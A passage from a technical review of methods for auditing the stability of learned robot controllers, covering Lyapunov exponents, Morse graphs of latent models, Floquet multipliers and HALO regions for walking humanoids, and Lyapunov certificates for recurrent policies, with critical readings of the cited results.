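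A robot can stay upright even when its motion has a positive exponent. Dreamer V3's highest exponent, 0.169, was on Walker Stand, where it earned 973 of a possible 1,000 points, so most of its chaotic motion must have consisted of acceptable ways of standing. Nobody could predict each joint's position 200 steps ahead, but an auditor may only need to know that the torso stays up.

Long-run frequencies can be predictable even when individual trajectories are not. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) illustrates this with the logistic map. For the version s(t+1) = 4s(t)(1 − s(t)), the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small gaps between trajectories double at each step on average. Yet from almost every starting value between 0 and 1, the state spends about 20.5% of its time above 0.9. An auditor could similarly measure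 how often a walking robot's torso drops below a safe height, if the runs are long enough and the robot is on an attractor.

Chaotic motion under a trained policy may not last. Some systems move chaotically for a long time and then permanently stop, and until then their Lyapunov exponents look the same as those of lasting chaos. If a walker had a 1% chance of falling in each run of 1,000 steps, 20 runs would contain no fall 82% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a fall. Sensitivity to small changes in state can also determine whether a robot falls. In one example from *GIFT*, an SAC humanoid fell while walking, but the fine-tuned policy kept it upright from the same starting position.

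A low exponent is no more reassuring, as Young and Pugeault's humanoids show. Each cell gives the total reward out of 1,000, followed by the largest exponent:

| Task | SAC | SAC, fine-tuned | PPO | PPO, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 937; 0.065 | 962; 0.0057 | 84; 0.012 | 13; 0.0036 |
| Walk | 920; 0.192 | 940; 0.0034 | 28; 0.012 | 3.7; 0.0048 |
| Run | 282; 0.206 | 346; 0.0040 | 12; 0.0096 | 7.6; 0.0064 |

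The original PPO humanoids hardly ever stood up, judging by their rewards, yet their exponents make them look far more stable than the original SAC ones. Fine-tuning made them more predictable but even less successful, because the best run available as a target was already a failure. A robot that comes to rest on the floor could even have a negative exponent if the auditor left out its position, since friction and joint damping remove small differences in its motion. Auditors therefore have to report the exponent with a label for the outcome, such as Vieira and colleagues' division of attractors into desired and undesired.

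An open-loop exponent helps to distinguish standing from lying down. It measures how quickly a disturbance would grow if the sequence of motor commands stayed the same. The exponents so far are closed-loop, because the policy responds to each disturbance. Close to upright, the pendulum from the earlier section has an open-loop exponent of ln 1.21 = 0.19 and, with the policy that remembers one reading, a closed-loop exponent of ln 0.84 = −0.17. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, interpret positive closed-loop exponents as the instability that a policy fails to suppress. A robot that balances well should have a high open-loop exponent and a low closed-loop one, whereas a robot lying still should have low values of both.

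In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) turned the sum of the positive open-loop exponents into a reward. Simulated pendulums trained on this reward alone swung up and balanced. When the team added a reward for forward speed, a walker ran with its torso at an average height of 1.19 metres. A walker trained only for speed moved almost as fast by scooting along the ground, with its torso at 0.46 metres. However, until the team added damping to the joints, some pendulums could earn the open-loop reward by spinning freely, and a hopper could earn it by thrashing. An auditor who uses open-loop exponents to check that a robot is standing therefore also has to measure its torso height.

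## Mapping success and failure attractors of a humanoid

The humanoids in the previous section needed an outcome label, because a robot lying on the floor can have as low a Lyapunov exponent as one that stands. A Morse graph is a finite map of the closed loop's attractors, such as standing or lying on the floor, and of the starting states that lead to each one. An auditor can use it to label a whole set of starting states by outcome. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados et al., 2022) applied the method to robot controllers. The method needs a simulator but no equations, so it also works for neural policies.

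### From cells to a graph

Vieira and colleagues explain the method in *MORALS* with a system of N variables. At each step, the first variable x₁ becomes arctan(4x₁) and all the others halve. The others die out, so x₁ decides the outcome. It has a repelling fixed point at 0, where the slope is 4, and attracting ones near 1.39 and −1.39, where the slope is about 0.12. For x₁ between −3 and 3, the method works as follows:

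1. Divide the range into cells. Five equal cells, a to e, are each 1.2 wide.
2. Run the system for one step from each cell and record which cells it can reach. Cell a leads to b, and b leads only to itself. The middle cell c spreads over b, c and d. Cell d leads only to itself, and e leads to d.
3. Collapse any group of cells that can all reach one another (a strongly connected component) into a single node. Here every cell stays separate.
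4. Keep the nodes that can lead back to themselves (b, c and d) and draw an arrow wherever a path leads from one to another. The result is the Morse graph, with arrows from c to b and from c to d.

Cells b and d have no arrows leading out, so they contain the attractors. Cell a can reach only b, so it belongs to b's region of attraction, and e likewise belongs to d's. Cell c can reach both, so its outcome is undecided at this resolution.

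The reachability in step 2 is exact here because the formula is known. A simulator gives only the successors of individual states, usually the corners of each cell. To avoid missing a reachable cell, the method draws a ball of radius Ld/2 around each corner's successor and counts every cell the ball touches as reachable. Here d is the cell's diameter and L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. *Morse Graphs* proves that if L is large enough and all of a cell's paths lead to the same attractor node, every state in the cell ends there.

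This margin requires a fine grid. In the example, L is 4, so with five cells the radius is 2.4 and all the cells merge into one node. Separating the two attractors takes at least 21 equal cells. With 21, three cells are undecided, or 14% of the range, although the true border is a single point. With 201, the undecided band is still three cells wide but covers only 1.5% of the range.

A coarse grid can also make slow motion look like an attractor, because a state that hardly moves in one step appears to return to its own cell. Vieira and colleagues found a single attractor node that covered 74% of the state space for a simulated car under a linear controller. That result certifies nothing false, but it is of little use.

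### The pendulum comparison

*MORALS*, by Vieira and colleagues, reports that a Morse graph recovered 97% of a pendulum's true region of attraction from 120,000 simulation steps. A Lyapunov neural network, which learns a Lyapunov function from simulated runs, recovered 98% but needed 667 million steps.

These two Morse-graph figures come from different methods. The plain method in *Morse Graphs* recovered 97% of the region from 6.6 million steps (65,536 starting points, each run for 100 steps). The 120,000-step figure comes from *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which replaced most of the simulation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. This version recovered 91% of the region, but at first it also wrongly assigned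 2% of the state space to it, and removing these errors took 900 more samples. The saving at nearly equal coverage is therefore about a hundredfold, not several thousandfold.

On the same pendulum under a trained SAC policy, the plain Morse graph recovered 98.5% of the region from 6.6 million steps, while the Lyapunov neural network recovered 30% from 342 million.

### Compressing a humanoid

A grid is hopeless for a humanoid. With 67 state variables, even two cells per variable would give 2⁶⁷ cells, or about 10²⁰. MORALS therefore first learns a latent space, a compressed description with only two or three numbers. It trains three networks together on recorded runs. An encoder E turns a state x into a latent point z, a decoder turns z back into a state, and a latent model g predicts the next latent point. Training penalises poor reconstruction and the mismatch

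‖g(E(x)) − E(x′)‖²,

where x′ is the state that actually followed x. The method then builds the Morse graph of g, using only cells near encoded data. (Werner and colleagues use a similar latent space to estimate regions of attraction for periodic walking.)

The humanoid's task, getting up from the floor, comes from *Learning to Get Up* (Tao, Gou and colleagues, 2022). One of the humanoid's Morse graphs had 12 nodes. One node contained the successful final states, four could lead to it, and the other seven could not. Vieira and colleagues merged the 12 into three nodes, labeled success, undecided and failure.

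Unlike a list of failed runs, the failure region includes starts that nobody tried, and if the map is right, a robot in that region will never stand up by itself, however long the test continues. More test runs would be most informative in the undecided band. An auditor should keep the seven failure nodes separate because they may need different remedies. Tao and colleagues note that training on this task easily gets stuck on variants of kneeling, and a policy that ends up kneeling has a different fault from one that never leaves the floor.

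### How many failures the map catches

Vieira and colleagues tested the maps on runs held out from training. Precision is the share of starts in the predicted success region that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful starts that fell in that region. The data for the three-fingered hand came from a physical robot.

| System | State variables | Training runs | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
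| Pendulum, linear controller | 4 | 1,024 | 94% | 85% |
| Pole on a cart, linear controller | 5 | 1,440 | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid getting up, SAC | 67 | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| Hand pushing a cube, PPO | 96 | 3,072 | 90% | 97% |
| Humanoid with limited speed, SAC | 67 | 1,000 | 78% | 96% |
| Hand lifting a cube, PPO | 54 | 1,915 | 65% | 100% |

The 91% precision of the humanoid's two-dimensional map is much less impressive than it looks, because the policy succeeds from 80–90% of starts and a map that labelled every start a success would have a precision of 80–90%. In one of the team's experiments, which used a three-dimensional latent space, the method returned the whole space as the success region, with 89% precision and 100% recall. About 89% of the test starts must therefore have succeeded, and the two-dimensional map barely improves on that. If both maps were tested on the same runs, the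 two-dimensional one placed roughly 65–80% of the failing starts in the success region.

The pendulum result is much stronger. Only 15–35% of its starts succeed, so 94% precision means the map mislabelled about 1–3% of the failing starts as successes. The result for the hand lifting a cube is the weakest. Policies in the two harder tasks succeed from 50–65% of starts, so the hand's 65% precision and 100% recall are what one would get by labelling every start a success. Some of the humanoid's errors in the limited-speed version may come from the labels, because a robot still getting up when the run ended counted as a failure.

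For the humanoid, quadrupling L to widen the safety margin raised precision only from 91% to 92%, while recall fell from 91% to 48%. The success region shrank, losing successful and failing starts at nearly the same rate. If the errors lay mainly along the border, the wider margin should have removed failing starts at a much higher rate, so the fault is probably in the learned encoder and latent model.

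Finding two attractors is also not independent evidence that the humanoid has two, because the team restarted every training attempt in which MORALS found fewer. The team also acknowledges that if the data include too few starts near the border, MORALS can miss it and report a single attractor. For a policy that usually succeeds, an auditor would have to deliberately collect starts that lead to failure.

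### Working from images

Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *V-MORALS*, replaced the state variables with video. They reduced each frame to a silhouette and encoded several consecutive frames together, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. For the humanoid, they rendered 200 frames per run from the MORALS data. They also tested an acrobot and a pole on a cart under policies trained by DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each cell below gives precision, then recall:

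| Task | Two latent dimensions | Three latent dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid, SAC | 91%; 38% | 100%; 73% |
| Pole on a cart, linear controller | 29%; 30% | 100%; 68% |
| Pole on a cart, DDPG | 73%; 14% | 99%; 73% |
| Acrobot, DDPG | 100%; 49% | 97%; 70% |
| Pendulum, linear controller | 41%; 88% | 100%; 47% |

With three dimensions, the humanoid's map missed more than a quarter of the successful starts but put no failing start in the success region. For an auditor, these errors are preferable to those of MORALS. However, the test was small, as the published ratios fit 182 successful runs, which would leave only about 20 to 45 failing runs at a success rate of 80–90%. At 95% confidence, the true rate of failing starts placed in the success region could still be as high as 14% if there were 20 failing runs, or 6% if there were 45.

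The training also used the outcome labels, through a loss term that pulls together latent points from runs with the same outcome and pushes apart those from runs with different outcomes. Two well-separated clusters therefore partly reflect the labels and don't show that the dynamics have two attractors. Vieira and colleagues had tried a milder version that separated only the final states. It lowered precision on the humanoid from 91% to 82%, which is below the precision of predicting success for every start.

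Image noise badly degraded the humanoid's map. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.30 in three dimensions, even though Aladin and colleagues had trained the model on noisy images. All their tests used simulated images.

For the pole on a cart, the map separated two kinds of failure, one with the pole hanging straight down and the other with it falling to the left. Merging all the failures would hide this difference. But a falling pole cannot stay where it is, so the second attractor is either a repeated motion, such as swinging, or an error of the learned model. Running the simulator for longer from that state would show which it is.

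### Whether the guarantee survives compression

Aladin and colleagues say their regions formally guarantee the long-term outcome, but their written definition doesn't support this. It assigns a cell to an attractor's region if any path from the cell leads to that attractor, whereas the theorem in *Morse Graphs* also requires that no path lead anywhere else. Under the looser definition, the middle cell of the arctan example belongs to both regions.

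A stricter definition would still guarantee only what happens in the latent model. Errors in the encoder and the predicted dynamics carry over into the graph, and a finer grid does not correct them.

Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, worked out when a result about the model carries over to the real system. They consider an attracting block, a set that the model maps into its own interior. Its tolerance τ is the margin left between the mapped set and the edge of the block. If f is the real system's update and

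‖g(E(x)) − E(f(x))‖ < τ

by a fixed margin for every real state x that the encoder places in the block, then those states form an attracting block of the real system and contain an attractor.

Suppose the latent model is z → arctan(4z). It maps the interval from 0.5 to 2 into the interval from 1.11 to 1.45, so the tolerance is 0.55. The model can be quite inaccurate on the first interval without invalidating the conclusion, as long as its error always stays below 0.55. Training is meant to achieve a low average error, which doesn't guarantee this.

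In practice, nobody can check every state of a humanoid. Bailon and colleagues considered verifying the condition impossible or computationally intractable, so they estimated the error and tolerance from samples. Their examples were population models and an equation for separating materials, not robots. The condition failed in all of them except the equation with two or three latent dimensions. In a 13-variable model of red coral, the sampled errors were about 7 and 31 times the tolerances of the two blocks. Even where the condition appeared to hold, sampling could have missed a larger error. *MORALS* and *V-MORALS* don't report this check.

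A failed check doesn't mean the map is wrong, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The coral map still identified both known stable states. But in a three-variable population model, the latent map had three attractors, while a direct computation on the original system found two. The extra one disappeared on a coarser grid. An auditor who finds a small, unexpected failure attractor should therefore run the real simulator from there before reporting it.

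The materials equation shows how useful such a map can be when the model is good. With three latent dimensions, the map left 40% of 10,000 starts undecided and assigned only 0.07% to the wrong outcome, compared with 57% and 0.6% with one dimension. The undecided starts need extra testing, but separating them keeps most of the model's uncertainty out of the success region. According to Bailon and colleagues, *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) proves that enough data and computation can recover any description of this kind. The proof does not establish whether 1,000 runs of a humanoid are enough. Proving a region for the actual closed loop requires other tools, such as stability certificates.

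Compression also has a limit that more training cannot remove. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) prove in *Autoencoding Dynamics* that if the data fill more dimensions than the latent space has, every continuous encoder gives some clearly different states the same code, so no decoder can reconstruct them all accurately. This is harmless if the merged states share an outcome, as in the arctan example, where an encoder can discard everything except x₁. But if one merged state leads to standing and another to a fall, the map must be wrong about at least one of them or leave both undecided. A humanoid's motion may settle onto a simple surface once it is nearly upright, but its fallen starting poses vary in many more ways.

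### Leaving out the hidden state

MORALS assumes that the recorded state determines the policy's action. This holds for the get-up policy of Tao and colleagues, which has no recurrent memory. With a recurrent policy, it holds only if the record includes the hidden state.

At k = 0.3 and x = 2.5, the two-variable machine from the first section moves either to 2.45 and recovers or to 3.05 and runs away, depending on its memory. If both cases were equally common, a latent model trained on x alone would learn to predict their average, 2.75, which is wrong either way. More data or smaller cells would not help, because x doesn't contain the missing information.

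A test that starts every run with an empty memory would miss this problem. Each starting position then has only one outcome, so a map that omits the hidden state can still score well.

Adding the hidden state to the record is necessary but may not be sufficient. For the LSTM quadruped, it would add 256 numbers, which the encoder would have to compress into the same two or three dimensions as the body's state. Training for reconstruction favours whatever varies most. The seven memory cells that this robot needs to recover from a hard push may vary little during normal walking, so the encoder could discard them. A short history of observations, like the frame sequences in V-MORALS, can reveal velocity and perhaps recent memory, but not what the policy stored before the sequence began.

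An auditor can test in simulation whether the outcome depends on the policy's hidden state as well as the robot's body state. The auditor chooses some body states, restarts the robot from each with several hidden states that the policy reached in other runs, and compares the outcomes. If the same body state sometimes leads to standing and sometimes to a fall, a map of body states alone cannot classify it correctly.

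## Step-to-step stability of a walking humanoid

A robot gets up from the floor once, but it repeats every stride of a walk, and an auditor can use the repetition to measure stability. Instead of following each start to wherever it ends, as a Morse graph does, the auditor compares each landing of a foot with the next. If x(n) is the closed loop's state just before the nth footstrike, the Poincaré map S gives

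x(n+1) = S(x(n)).

### Why a gait is a fixed point

A steady gait is a fixed point x* of this map only in suitable coordinates. A walking robot is further along the floor at each landing, so the analyst measures its position relative to the foot. Otherwise a robot that started a metre ahead would stay a metre ahead, and the map would have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 however good the gait was. Left and right landings are also mirror images, so *Asymptotically Stable Walking of a Five-Link Underactuated 3D Bipedal Robot* (Chevallereau, Grizzle and Shih, 2010) swaps the roles of the legs after every step.

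Timing needs no such correction if the policy has no clock. Shifting the state forward along the orbit changes when the foot lands but not the robot's state at landing. The step-to-step map therefore does not include the neutral direction that gives a freely running cycle a Lyapunov exponent of zero.

The gait is stable if all eigenvalues of A, the Jacobian of S at x*, lie inside the unit circle. These eigenvalues are called Floquet multipliers, and the largest modulus among them determines how quickly small disturbances eventually fade.

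| Multiplier | Disturbance left after 1 step | After 5 steps | Steps until less than 10% is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 4 |
| 0.89 | 89% | 56% | 20 |
| −2.09 | 209%, on the opposite side | about 40 times the original | never |

The first row is Ahn and Hogan's point-mass walker. The last two come from Chevallereau and colleagues, who simulated a biped with a torso, two knees and no ankle motors. They first searched for the gait that needed the least motor effort, which had multipliers of 0.888, −0.695 and −2.089. The last exceeds 1 in modulus, so the robot could not sustain this gait even though it was periodic. They then searched for the gait that minimized the largest modulus, and all three multipliers had a modulus of about 0.89. Each step of that gait takes 0.175 seconds, so a disturbance takes about 3.5 seconds to shrink to a tenth of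 its size.

To estimate A, one simulates two runs from the same landing to the next, with a single state variable shifted slightly up in one run and slightly down in the other, and divides the difference between the two resulting states by the total shift. This takes two short runs per variable and works for any policy.

### What the multipliers leave out

A disturbance can grow before it fades, even if every multiplier is below 1. Suppose A has rows (0.8, 2) and (0, 0.5), so its multipliers are 0.8 and 0.5. A deviation of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) after one step and (2.6, 0.25) after two. It doesn't shrink below its original size until the ninth step, and a real robot might have fallen by then.

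Multipliers also don't measure the size of the basin of attraction. Ossadnik, Jensen and Haddadin (2024), in *ULT-model*, simulated a one-legged hopper with two gaits whose multipliers were roughly comparable and all inside the unit circle. When they lowered the starting height by 7.5%, the hopper returned to one gait but diverged from the other. The gait it returned to used settings from the middle of the range in which the model could hop for 100 steps, while the other used settings at the edge of that range.

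So an auditor who has checked the multipliers still needs to know how far from x* the robot can land and recover.

### How HALO estimates the region

Werner and colleagues designed HALO to estimate that region for policies trained by reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train three feedforward policies: one to bounce a ball on a paddle to a set height, one to drive a planar hopper forward, and one to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid walk at a constant speed. They ran each policy from many starting states and recorded positions and velocities just before every impact.

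| | Paddle-ball | Hopper | G1 humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers in the recorded state | 4 | 8 | 59 |
| Latent dimensions | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training sequences | 40,960 | 81,920 | 108,403 |
| Impacts per sequence | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Like MORALS, HALO trains an encoder E, a decoder D and a latent model g, but in HALO one application of g covers the motion from one impact to the next. Training also penalises errors that build up over a full sequence, and it keeps the latent variables spread out so that the encoder can't map everything to one point.

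The choice of latent dimension rests on the idea that landings settle onto a smooth surface inside the full state space. If the surface has k dimensions, 2k latent dimensions are always enough to represent it without loss. The G1's 12 latent dimensions are therefore always enough for a surface of up to six dimensions, but the paper doesn't report how many dimensions the G1's surface has. It cites Kvalheim and Sontag for the claim that fewer latent dimensions can be enough if the encoder only has to work on part of the surface.

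On 3,000 test sequences per system, the prediction error fell as the sequence went on. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If all the sequences end in the same gait, a model that always converges to that gait will predict the later landings correctly even if it predicts the early ones badly.

The region itself comes from a Lyapunov function for the latent map:

1. Shift the coordinates so that the latent fixed point is at 0, and compute the Jacobian Q of g there.
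2. Solve QᵀPQ − P + I = 0 for the matrix P, where I is the identity.
3. Define V(z) = zᵀPz.
4. Using the full nonlinear g, find the latent points where V does not rise from one impact to the next.
5. Take the largest c for which the whole set V ≤ c lies among those points.

The equation in step 2 has a positive definite solution only if all the eigenvalues of Q have modulus below 1, so solving it also applies the Floquet test to the learned map. In the linearised map, V then falls by exactly the squared length of z at each step. In the example above, V falls from 35.9 to 34.9 after one step and to about 30.7 after two, while the deviation more than doubles. P weights the directions so that temporary growth isn't mistaken for instability.

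Step 5 is the weak step. The boundary of the set in step 4 depends on a neural network and has no simple shape, so the team samples it. A finite sample can miss the place where V first starts to rise, which makes c too large. The team calls the resulting estimate conservative, which is plausible because a quadratic V usually captures only part of a basin, but the sampling error enlarges the estimate, which is unsafe. Replacing the samples with a proof would require formal verification.

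### The check in simulation

To test the region, Werner and colleagues drew 2,000 latent points from it, decoded them into full robot states and ran the simulator from each. A run counted as stable if the robot's height stayed above a threshold for 150 steps. The success rate was 99.9 ± 0.1%. For comparison, they took starting points from a plain grid over a cube in the latent space, and only 75.6 ± 10.1% of those runs were stable on the G1.

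The comparison is much less demanding than it looks. The cube is as wide as the region's longest axis, and in 12 dimensions nearly all of a cube's volume lies far from its centre. Four grid values per dimension give about 16.8 million points. If the values run from one face of the cube to the other, the innermost grid points are 1.15 times as far from the gait as the region's furthest point, so none of the grid falls inside the region. If the values are the centres of four equal intervals, at most 4,096 points can fall inside. A typical grid point is roughly two to two and a half times as far from the gait as the region's furthest point.

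The two percentages therefore mostly show that starting near the gait is safer than starting far from it. A better baseline would be a ball of the same volume as the region.

The 75.6% also suggests that the robot can recover from many landings far outside the estimate. Werner and colleagues write in their abstract that the models predict the boundaries of the full robot's region of attraction. The G1 result supports the more modest claim that the models identify a core of that region, where the robot almost always stays up. One could look for the boundary by enlarging the estimated region in stages until falls become common.

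The test also doesn't show that the robot returns to its gait, since a robot that stays up by shuffling on the spot or settling into a limp would pass. If the 150 steps are control steps, which the policy takes 50 times a second, the test lasted only three seconds. Recording V at each landing would be more informative, because a Lyapunov function should keep decreasing from one landing to the next.

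An average over 2,000 points can also hide a dangerous direction. In two dimensions, the directions within 30 degrees of a given one make up a sixth of the total. In 12 dimensions they make up about one in 15,000, and 2,000 evenly spread points would miss them all 88% of the time. Failures in those directions hardly affect the success rate. But real disturbances are not spread evenly, and if shoves from the side pushed the robot that way, it could fail often in a region with a 99.9% success rate.

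The 59 recorded numbers also omit part of the state, namely the gait clock and the 23 previous actions that the G1's policy takes as input. The latent map can therefore treat two landings as the same when they lead to different next steps, as can a map that omits a recurrent policy's hidden state. Starting the simulator from a decoded state also requires values for the clock and previous actions, and Werner and colleagues don't say which they used. If they used the normal values every time, the test never included a robot whose foot had landed early or late relative to the gait clock.

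An auditor can also use the region for a push in mid-stride, by simulating the motion up to the next footstrike and checking whether the robot's state is then inside the region. The same region can serve for every push timing, which is useful because the LSTM quadruped's recovery depended strongly on when in the stride it was pushed.

### Nine steps on the real robot

Werner and colleagues also compared the model with a physical G1 over nine steps. They plotted the measured landings, the same landings after encoding and decoding, and the latent model's predictions. They don't give a numerical error in the text.

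Comparing the measured landings with their encoded and decoded versions tests whether the autoencoder, trained only on simulated data, can represent real landings. The predictions test the latent map, but the test is weak if the robot was walking steadily, because a model that always predicted the average landing would also do well. The paper doesn't describe a push during the nine steps, and even with one, a single rollout couldn't test the edge of the region.

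The multipliers would be a better target for a hardware test. One could give the robot a moderate shove, record the next ten or so landings and check whether the deviation shrinks at the predicted rate. This wouldn't require special equipment, not even a contact sensor, since foot height, joint torques or sudden changes in velocity can each show when a foot lands.

### From the latent map to the whole robot

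The mathematical case for HALO is a theorem about M, the surface on which the landings settle. The theorem assumes that a landing on M always leads to another landing on M, that encoding and decoding lose nothing on M, and that g reproduces the step-to-step map there exactly. Running the robot for n steps is then the same as encoding the state, applying g to it n times and decoding the result, so if the latent point converges to z*, the robot converges to the gait.

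The theorem is sound, but it only covers robots that land exactly on M. Consider a machine with two variables that change from step to step by

x → 0.5x,  y → 1.2y.

The machine is unstable. Any error in y grows by 20% per step, from 1% of a dangerous size to the full size in about 25 steps. Yet an encoder that keeps x and a decoder that returns (x, 0) satisfy the theorem, because the line y = 0 is an invariant surface on which every state converges. Every decoded state would also pass the simulation test, since decoding always sets y to zero.

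The G1's check has the same limitation. The decoder generated all the test states, so they lie on a surface of at most 12 dimensions in a 58-dimensional state space. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that convergence towards M from the remaining directions "remains an assumption".

In older work on walking robots, the designer ensured this convergence. *Virtual Constraints and Hybrid Zero Dynamics for Realizing Underactuated Bipedal Locomotion* (2017) gives the conditions under which stability on the surface and stability of the full robot are equivalent. Impacts must not throw a robot off the surface when it is already on it, and the controller must drive deviations from the surface to zero quickly, because an impact can enlarge them. If each landing triples a deviation, the controller has to cut it to less than a third before the next landing. Chevallereau and colleagues built their controller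 to remove the whole deviation by the middle of each step, so three variables were enough for a robot that would otherwise need 15.

There is some indirect evidence that a PPO policy draws the humanoid's landings toward a surface, although nobody designed it to. If landings from varied starts cluster around a surface, something must be drawing them in, but this inference depends on which landings are in the data.

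One can easily test the assumption near the gait by estimating the multipliers of the full robot directly, without an autoencoder. The G1 has 58 mechanical dimensions, one clock phase and 23 previous actions, so two runs per dimension would take about 160 simulated steps. This would reveal a multiplier above 1 in any direction, on or off the surface. The result may be noisy, since Chevallereau and colleagues warn that such estimates are sensitive to the size of the shift. For larger disturbances, one could push the robot off the surface and measure the distance between x and D(E(x)) at each landing. If the assumption is right, this distance should shrink quickly.

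The theorem also assumes perfect networks. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, whose work inspired HALO's training losses, calculated what remains when the latent model is slightly wrong. Suppose V shrinks by at least a factor ρ per step in the latent model, the model's error is never more than γ, and V changes by at most L per unit of latent distance. Then on the real system

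V(n) ≤ ρⁿ V(0) + Lγ/(1 − ρ).

The last term does not decay, so the bound guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the gait. With Lγ = 0.02, V is guaranteed to settle below 0.1 if ρ = 0.8, but only below 0.4 if ρ = 0.95. The same modelling error therefore loosens the bound more for a gait that recovers slowly. If the last term exceeds the region's limit c, the guarantee no longer holds.

Werner and colleagues report average errors, but γ has to cover the worst state in the region. Bailon and colleagues found the same gap hard to close for latent Morse graphs. Lutkus and colleagues point out that when the encoder discards dimensions, the full state can be far from zero even if the latent state is near zero, as in the example with x and y.

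A different study of the G1 measured convergence on the robot's own variables. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) trained a policy to follow a precomputed gait, with a reward that is highest when a Lyapunov-like function of the tracking error is small and falling. They started the robot from standing and found that the error, measured at each foot impact, shrank as the robot settled into the gait. HALO's height threshold can't provide this kind of evidence, although the evidence here comes from a single kind of start. Their stability proof doesn't extend to this robot because it applies only to optimal policies that hold a system at a point. They leave impacts and periodic orbits to future work.

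### Landings that slide or bounce

Before training, Werner and colleagues removed as faulty any impacts in which the foot slid or chattered (made and broke contact in quick succession). Such impacts also complicate the multiplier test. Zhang and colleagues show that the matrix A in this test is a product of the linearised motion before an impact, the linearised impact and the linearised motion after it. The linearised impact exists only if a small change in the landing causes a small, proportional change in the velocities afterwards. This can fail at the point where a foot begins to slip, because friction holds the foot in place only up to a limit. Chatter violates another condition, that the robot must be clear of the next impact once the current one is over. Chevallereau and colleagues likewise assume that the foot neither slips nor rebounds.

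The excluded landings are probably among those an auditor most wants to know about. Suppose that the foot grips when the sideways error at landing is below 0.3 and slides otherwise. The error halves by the next step if the foot grips and grows by 40% if it slides. The true multiplier at the gait is then 0.5, and the true region of attraction ends at 0.3. But data without slides contain only the halving, and a smooth model fitted to them could predict halving for errors of any size. It would predict that an error of 0.4 falls to 0.2, when it actually rises to 0.56 and then to 0.78.

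Pruning can also make the policy look better overall. A robot that is about to fall is more likely to skid or stumble, so removing those impacts probably discards more failures than recoveries. The remaining landings would cluster more closely around the surface than the full set does, which weakens the indirect evidence that the surface is attracting. Werner and colleagues don't report how many impacts they removed or how those runs ended.

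The simulation check partly makes up for this. It starts from the estimated region and counts any fall, including one that begins with a slip several steps later. The 99.9% therefore suggests that slips rarely bring the robot down when it starts close to its gait, at least at the simulator's friction level. A wet floor would lower the grip limit and could shrink the region. An auditor could repeat the check at several friction levels, and could also restart the simulator from the discarded landings to see how many end in a fall.

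## Stability certificates for recurrent controllers

HALO estimates its region from samples, and a Morse graph of a latent model includes the model's errors, so both can miss a small set of bad starting states. A stability certificate is a proof about every state in a region, including those nobody simulated. For a recurrent policy, the proof has to cover the plant state x and the hidden state h together, because the same body position can lead to recovery or to a fall depending on h.

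The usual proof is a Lyapunov function V(x, h) of the joint state, with the target placed at the origin. Its decrease condition is

V(x⁺, h⁺) < V(x, h)

for every state except the target in some region Q, where x⁺ and h⁺ are the values one step later.

### From a decrease condition to a certified region

The decrease condition alone does not prove stability. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give the counterexample x⁺ = 2x on the interval from −½ to ½, with V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5. The system is unstable because the state doubles at every step, but V still falls at every step, for instance from 3.10 at x = 0.25 to 2.81 at x = 0.5. V is never negative, but it has a maximum at the origin instead of a minimum, so it decreases as the state moves away from the origin.

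A guarantee requires a sublevel set (all states with V ≤ c) that contains the target in its interior and lies entirely inside Q. V falls from any state in this set, so the next state is also in the set. The state therefore stays where V decreases, and it converges to the target. The largest such set is the certified region of attraction. In the counterexample, no value of c works because every sublevel set includes points at or near x = ±2, outside the interval.

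If one has checked V only on Q, one must also account for jumps over its boundary, since the system moves in discrete steps. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) surrounds Q with a ring wide enough that no single step can cross it, and sets c just below the lowest value of V in the ring. A state in Q with V at most c could leave Q only by landing in the ring, where V is higher than c, which contradicts the decrease.

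Failing to find a certificate does not prove that a policy is unstable. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding whether a loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron. Practical methods therefore search only for proofs of a limited form, and a stable policy may have no proof of that form.

### Quadratic constraints

The nonlinear units in the network are the main obstacle to a proof. One way around them is to replace each unit with an inequality. In the two-variable machine from the first section, the command is −k tanh(h). While h stays between −2.53 and 2.53, w = tanh(h) lies between 0.39h and h, so

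(w − 0.39h)(h − w) ≥ 0.

The analyst now ignores the formula for tanh and treats w as a free variable that obeys only this inequality. By a result called the S-lemma, V falls for every such w if there is a number λ ≥ 0 with

V(x⁺, h⁺) − V(x, h) + λ(w − 0.39h)(h − w) < 0

for all nonzero (x, h, w). The λ term is never negative where the inequality holds, so the change in V must be negative there. If V is quadratic, the whole expression is quadratic, and the condition says that a certain matrix is negative definite. Its entries are linear in λ and in the coefficients of V. Finding suitable numbers is then a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem for which reliable solvers exist.

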